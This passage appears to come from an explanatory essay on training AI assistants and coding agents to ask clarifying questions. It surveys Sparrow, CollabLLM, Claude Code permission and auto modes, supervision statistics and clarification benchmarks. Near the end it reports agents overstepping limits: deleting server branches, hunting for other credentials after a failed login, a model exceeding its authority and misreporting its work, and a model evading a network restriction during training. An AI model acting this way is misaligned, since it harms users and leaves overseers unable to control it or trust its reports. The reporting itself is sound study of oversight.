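The team trained separate reward models on the two kinds of judgement. The preference model scores how good a reply is. The rule model takes a rule and the conversation as input and estimates how likely the assistant is to have broken the rule. The team then trained Sparrow by rewarding replies that people would like and that followed the rules.

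Sparrow could also search the web. The model wrote a query, software sent it to Google and added an extract from a web page to the model's input, and the model then wrote its reply. In that input, the query and the extract appeared as turns in the conversation, alongside those of the user and Sparrow. Raters could see the extract too, which made factual claims easier to check.

Sparrow's evidence supported its answers to factual questions 78% of the time. When people tried to make it break a rule, they succeeded 8% of the time. The tests of Hi Robot included no comparable measure of how often the system broke a limit. But the 8% figure covers only the rules Sparrow's team thought to write down and the tricks its raters tried.

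The Playhouse team in turn named Sparrow as a source of ideas for training its game agents.

### Rewarding a good guess over a good question

Christiano's raters watched a stretch of behaviour, but raters of chat assistants usually judge one reply at a time, which probably discourages assistants from asking questions. Suppose someone asks for a plan for a weekend in Rome, and one reply gives a detailed plan while the other asks how much they want to spend. The plan looks more helpful, and the rater never finds out that the hotel costs three times what the person can afford. Ratings may not be the only reason assistants rarely ask questions, since the people who played the assistant in the data Shaikh and colleagues studied rarely asked for clarification either.

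Guessing causes the most trouble when a person explains a task bit by bit, as TEACh's Commanders did when asking for coffee. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) tested this by splitting complete instructions into pieces. For a mathematics problem, a simulated user first asked the main question, such as how long something would take, then gave one fact or condition per message.

Models did 39% worse on average when a simulated user gave them the instruction in pieces over several messages than when they received it all at once. They could still solve many of the problems, but their results varied much more from one attempt to the next. They often assumed the missing details, gave a full answer too early and then stuck to it when later messages contradicted it. The simulated user volunteered the missing details, so a model didn't need to ask good questions, only to wait or to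 discard its first answer. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and the drop may be smaller for current ones.

*CollabLLM* (2025) changes what training rewards. Instead of scoring a reply by itself, it simulates several ways the conversation could continue and scores the complete conversations:

reward for reply m = average of R(conversation so far + m + simulated continuation | g)

Here g is the user's goal and R scores how well the whole conversation served that goal. The score can account for the user's time as well as the result.

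Suppose a guess about the trip has a 30% chance of being right. A conversation that starts with a right guess scores 0.9, and one that starts with a wrong guess scores 0.4 because the user has to correct the mistake. Guessing therefore averages 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.55. Suppose also that asking about the budget first makes the conversation longer, but that it scores 0.8 four times out of five and 0.4 otherwise. Asking then averages 0.72, so training reinforces asking. If the guess had a 90% chance of being right, guessing would average 0.85, and training would reinforce guessing instead. This is the same trade-off as in the earlier rule for when to ask, except that the estimates come from simulations.

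In a study with 201 people, the resulting assistant raised users' satisfaction by 17.6% and reduced the time they spent by 10.4%. The time saved is encouraging because questions could easily have made the conversations slower. But the training depends on a language model playing the user. If that simulated user is unrealistically cooperative, the assistant will overestimate how useful its questions are with real people and underestimate the effort of answering them.

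## Coding agents: asking, approving and interrupting

A coding agent is a language model that can edit files, run commands and use online services. A person can ignore a chat assistant's plan if it guesses their hotel budget wrongly, but a coding agent acts on its guesses. According to Anthropic, its agent gathers information, acts, checks the result and repeats this until the task is done. A coding agent has no body, but it poses the same problem as a household robot because people give it a short request and it takes many steps on its own, some of them hard to undo.

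Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives examples adapted from the company's log of incidents. One user asked an agent to "clean up old branches". Branches are separate lines of work on a program, which can be stored on a person's own computer or on a server shared with colleagues. The agent listed the branches on the server and issued a command to delete those that matched a pattern, although the user may have meant only the ones on their own computer. Another user said "cancel my job". The agent picked the job with the most similar name, which could have been a colleague's, and tried to delete it. The agent did not ask for clarification in either case, whereas SHRDLU asked which pyramid the user meant when there were three.

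### What the person and the agent can say

Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, offers several kinds of exchange:

| Exchange | Who starts it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Plan for approval | Agent | "I'll list the merged branches, then delete the local copies." |
| Question with options | Agent | "Local branches only, or the server too?" |
| Permission request | Agent | "Run this delete command?" |
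| Interruption | Person | "Stop, not the server." |
| Standing instruction | Person, in advance | "Never delete branches on the server." |

Anthropic's *Permission modes*, part of the product's documentation, explains how the person chooses between these. In plan mode, the agent explores the program and writes a plan, and it normally can't edit anything until the person approves the plan. The person can approve the plan and let the agent work, approve it but check every edit, say what to change, or rewrite it themselves. The agent sets out many assumptions at once in the plan and waits for an answer, whereas SHRDLU printed its assumption about what "it" meant and went ahead.

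In manual mode, the agent asks permission before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network. These requests differ from clarification questions, which the agent asks to find out what the person wants. If a command would delete a colleague's branch, a permission request can prevent this only if the person notices the branch in the command.

A refusal can also be ambiguous. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, points out that agents look for another route when someone denies permission. This is useful if the person objected only to opening a particular file, but it feels like overreach if they objected to the whole idea.

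Standing instructions usually go in a text file called CLAUDE.md. The agent reads the file, but nothing forces it to comply, and Anthropic's troubleshooting guide has an entry for "Claude isn't following my CLAUDE.md". A person who needs certainty can write a deny rule, which makes the software block matching actions in every mode.

### How people supervise Claude Code

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined millions of interactions from late 2025 and early 2026. Some came from Claude Code, where the researchers could follow whole sessions. Others came from businesses that use Anthropic's models in their own software, where the researchers could see only single actions. To protect privacy, a Claude model, rather than the researchers, read the conversations and sorted them into categories.

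A turn runs from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks the person something or is interrupted. Half of all turns lasted less than about 45 seconds. The cutoff for the longest one in a thousand rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes in the three months to January 2026.

Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it. On the most complex tasks it did so more than twice as often, according to *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice (update from Anthropic)*. It also asked more than twice as often on those tasks as on the simplest ones, which suggests that its questions have some connection to real difficulty. These were the commonest reasons for stopping, from samples of 500,000 turns and 500,000 interruptions:

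| Why the agent stopped | Share | Why the person interrupted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% | To supply missing context or a correction | 32% |
| To get test results or diagnostic information | 21% | The agent was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | They had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| To get passwords or other access | 12% | They wanted to do the next step themselves | 7% |
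| To get approval for an action | 11% | To change what they wanted | 5% |

Only 13% of the agent's stops were clearly about an incomplete request, though some of its stops to offer a choice between approaches may also have been. At most about a third of people's interruptions were corrections. The totals therefore don't show that the agent catches more misunderstandings than people do. Like TEACh's Followers, it often asked for something it needed to carry out a request it already understood.

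People with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while those with 750 did so in over 40%. More experienced people also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% among people with around ten sessions. Anthropic interprets this as a shift in strategy from approving each step to watching the agent and stepping in when something goes wrong.

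That is plausible, but the study doesn't count how often people refused permission. Elsewhere, Anthropic reports that users accept 93% of permission requests. If a turn contains five requests and the person independently refuses each one 7% of the time, they will refuse at least one in about 30% of turns. Refusals probably cluster, so the real figure may be lower. Still, a person who switches from approving each action to watching the agent could easily object less often overall while interrupting more. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* notes that even experienced users intervene in fewer than 10% of steps.

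Anthropic attributes the rise in automatic approval to trust that builds gradually. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests that repeated approval may instead come from habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver. Usage records would look the same under either explanation. The people with 750 sessions are also those who liked the product enough to keep using it, so the figures may partly reflect differences between users rather than changes in each user over time.

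Anthropic studied its own product, used its own model to classify the data, and reached conclusions that suit its business, including that regulators shouldn't require a person to approve every action. It found that people were involved in 87% of individual actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on the most complex. The true figures are probably lower, because Claude tends to label actions as involving a person when they don't. The company acknowledges this and several other weaknesses, but nobody outside it can check the conversations.

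The study's figures on asking and approving probably don't describe how people use Claude Code now, because the product has changed. Recent versions start in auto mode, where a second model reviews actions in place of the person. Anthropic says this mode also nudges the agent to keep working without stopping for clarifying questions, unless the person's instructions call for them. The study had called such questions an important kind of oversight and encouraged other developers to train models to ask them.

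### Noticing that a request is incomplete

Usage records can't show how often the agent should have asked and didn't. *Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) measured this with 500 real problem reports from open-source software projects, each with tests that check whether a fix works. GPT-4o wrote a vague summary of each report, leaving out the details needed for a fix. The researchers gave models either the full report or the summary, and recorded whether the model asked anything in its first three turns.

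| Model | Missed gaps, told it could ask | Needless questions, told it could ask | Missed gaps, strongly urged to ask | Needless questions, strongly urged to ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44% | 8% | 18% | 3% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 81% | 0% | 10% | 36% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 97% | 0% | 66% | 6% |
| Deepseek-v2 | 31% | 30% | 94% | 4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 57% | 46% | 6% | 93% |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |

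"Missed gaps" is the share of vague summaries on which the model asked nothing, and "needless questions" is the share of full reports on which it asked something. Urging Llama to ask made it ask about nearly everything. When urged, only Sonnet 4 both missed few gaps and rarely asked needless questions. Its predecessor, Sonnet 3.5, missed far more gaps when only told that it could ask, so newer models can be better at this. But Qwen 3 Coder, which is about as good at programming as Sonnet 4, never asked anything.

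The summaries should have been easy to recognise as incomplete, because GPT-4o had removed error messages and code from them. Real vague reports usually include some of both. An agent that misses these gaps will probably miss subtler ones.

In a separate test, Vijayvargiya and colleagues told the models that some details were hidden and required them to ask. A simulated user, again GPT-4o, answered from the full report. Every model fixed significantly more problems than it had with the summary alone, with gains of up to 74%. Sonnet 4 reached 89% of the success rate it had when given the full report, while Llama reached only 54% of its own.

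The two Sonnet models did well with about four questions per problem because they searched the code first and asked only for what they couldn't find there. Qwen asked six, and sometimes searched for a file after the user had told it where the file was. Deepseek asked about code details that a person reporting a bug wouldn't know. The robot arm that moved its camera before asking also benefited from looking first, and a coding agent can usually look around much faster than an arm can.

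A model may also skip asking questions because it has already seen the answer. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026) avoids this set of problems because leading models have memorised many of them. It removes three to five facts from each of its own tasks and lets the agent ask a person questions, but the agent gets an answer only if it asks about one of the missing facts, not if it asks something vague like "anything else I should know?"

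Most earlier tests involved short functions or repairs to existing programs. *ICAE-Bench* (2026) argues that missing requirements matter more in a new project, where they can affect its whole structure. *SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 100 tasks based on jobs from the freelance website Upwork, for which clients had paid at least $4,000 each. The agent can first ask a simulated client an unlimited number of questions, then builds the software without further help. It succeeds only if the software passes every test.

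The researchers measured the value of asking with two of the nine models they tested:

| Model | No questions | Questions first | Complete requirements from the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 6% | 49% | 75% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 5% | 39% | 71% |

Asking questions raised the chance of success from almost none to a reasonable one. Luna still scored 26 points lower than it did with the complete requirements, so its questions missed things or it misunderstood the answers. Misunderstanding was the smaller problem, since the nine models got between 2.8% and 6.4% wrong when Li and colleagues quizzed them on requirements that the client had fully explained. GPT-6 Astra built the most working software, at 67%, but it may have had an advantage because the researchers had used it to help write the tasks and tests.

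These results are weak evidence of whether the 2026 models notice gaps unprompted, because they had instructions to clarify important details. They also faced no penalty for asking questions, and a second model checked the client's answers for accuracy before the agent saw them. In the original Upwork conversations with real clients, however, about 31% of the requirements missing from the first request came up after the first quarter of the conversation. An agent that asks all its questions at the start can't learn what the client hasn't thought of yet, so the client will have to interrupt.

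### Approving without reading

A careful person would accept 93% of proposed actions if 93% of them were fine, so that acceptance rate doesn't prove that people approve carelessly. Asking people what they do gives better evidence. In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), only three of 16 participants said they read permission requests carefully, and 13 said they chose "Always Allow" simply to make the requests go away. That is a small group, but accident reports also suggest that people approve carelessly. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) collected 290 reports of agents damaging files. The user had switched on automatic approval in 80 of them, and the request hadn't made clear what the action would do in 31.

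Users can't always tell from an approval request what the agent will do. A request that shows only "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it runs whatever is in that script. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most requests in commercial products consist of a single-line raw command.

One remedy is for the agent to ask less often. Anthropic reports that letting Claude Code act freely inside a sandbox, a closed-off area where it can do little damage, cut the number of requests by 84%. Another remedy is to limit what an "always" permission covers. The system tested in *Options, Not Clicks* attached a boundary to every lasting permission, such as allowing email only to addresses at one company. Participants gave lasting permission more often than with ordinary requests, but each permission covered less.

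In auto mode, a model reviews and approves most actions in place of the person. It sees the person's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so a persuasive excuse can't sway it. In Anthropic's tests, it blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions and let through 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone further than the user wanted. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 10% to 30%. Somebody had refused or flagged all 52 actions, so the tests don't show how well the model catches those that people overlook.

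The reviewing model usually recognised that the missed actions were dangerous, but it wrongly concluded that the user had consented to them. When a user said "clean up the PR", meaning a proposed set of changes, the model took this as permission for a force-push, a command that can overwrite the project's shared history. As with the cup and the edge of the table, somebody has to decide how much a short remark covers. Anthropic advises against using auto mode in place of careful human review where mistakes would be serious.

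### When a stated limit doesn't hold

A user can tell the agent "don't push", meaning not to send changes to the server. In auto mode, the reviewing model will then block such actions until the user lifts the ban. But Anthropic warns that the ban exists only in the conversation, so it may disappear when the software shortens a conversation that has grown too long. The agent can then break a limit that the user believes is still in force. A deny rule avoids this, provided the user can describe in advance exactly what to block.

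A model may also ignore a limit that is still in its context. OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in ChatGPT and its coding agent, Codex, in October 2026, but shelved the release in September after internal tests. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that the model tended to exceed its authority without checking back, and that in some tests it misreported what it had done. Misreporting makes the first problem much harder to manage, because a person who no longer approves each step relies on the agent's account of its work.

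OpenAI had made progress on what it calls "model laziness", where a model gives up before finishing a difficult task. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said it was hard to balance persistence against staying within limits, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*. An incident in Anthropic's log suggests why. An agent that couldn't log in to a service began searching the computer for other passwords and keys. A failed login can be a technical fault that a good worker would get around, or it can mean that the agent isn't supposed to have access. The error message may be the same in both cases, so the agent should have asked.

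The press accounts rely largely on one *Wall Street Journal* report. They describe GPT-6.1 Astra as more deceptive than its predecessor and worse at staying within users' limits, but give no figures for either. Still, OpenAI's decision to hold back the product shows that it considered the problem serious, and that a more capable model isn't automatically better at keeping to its instructions.

Barriers outside the model can fail too. On 20 September, a different OpenAI model that was supposed to be offline got around a network restriction during training and reached a public chatbot. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that a monitoring system raised the alarm after 15 minutes. OpenAI stopped the training run about two and a half hours later.
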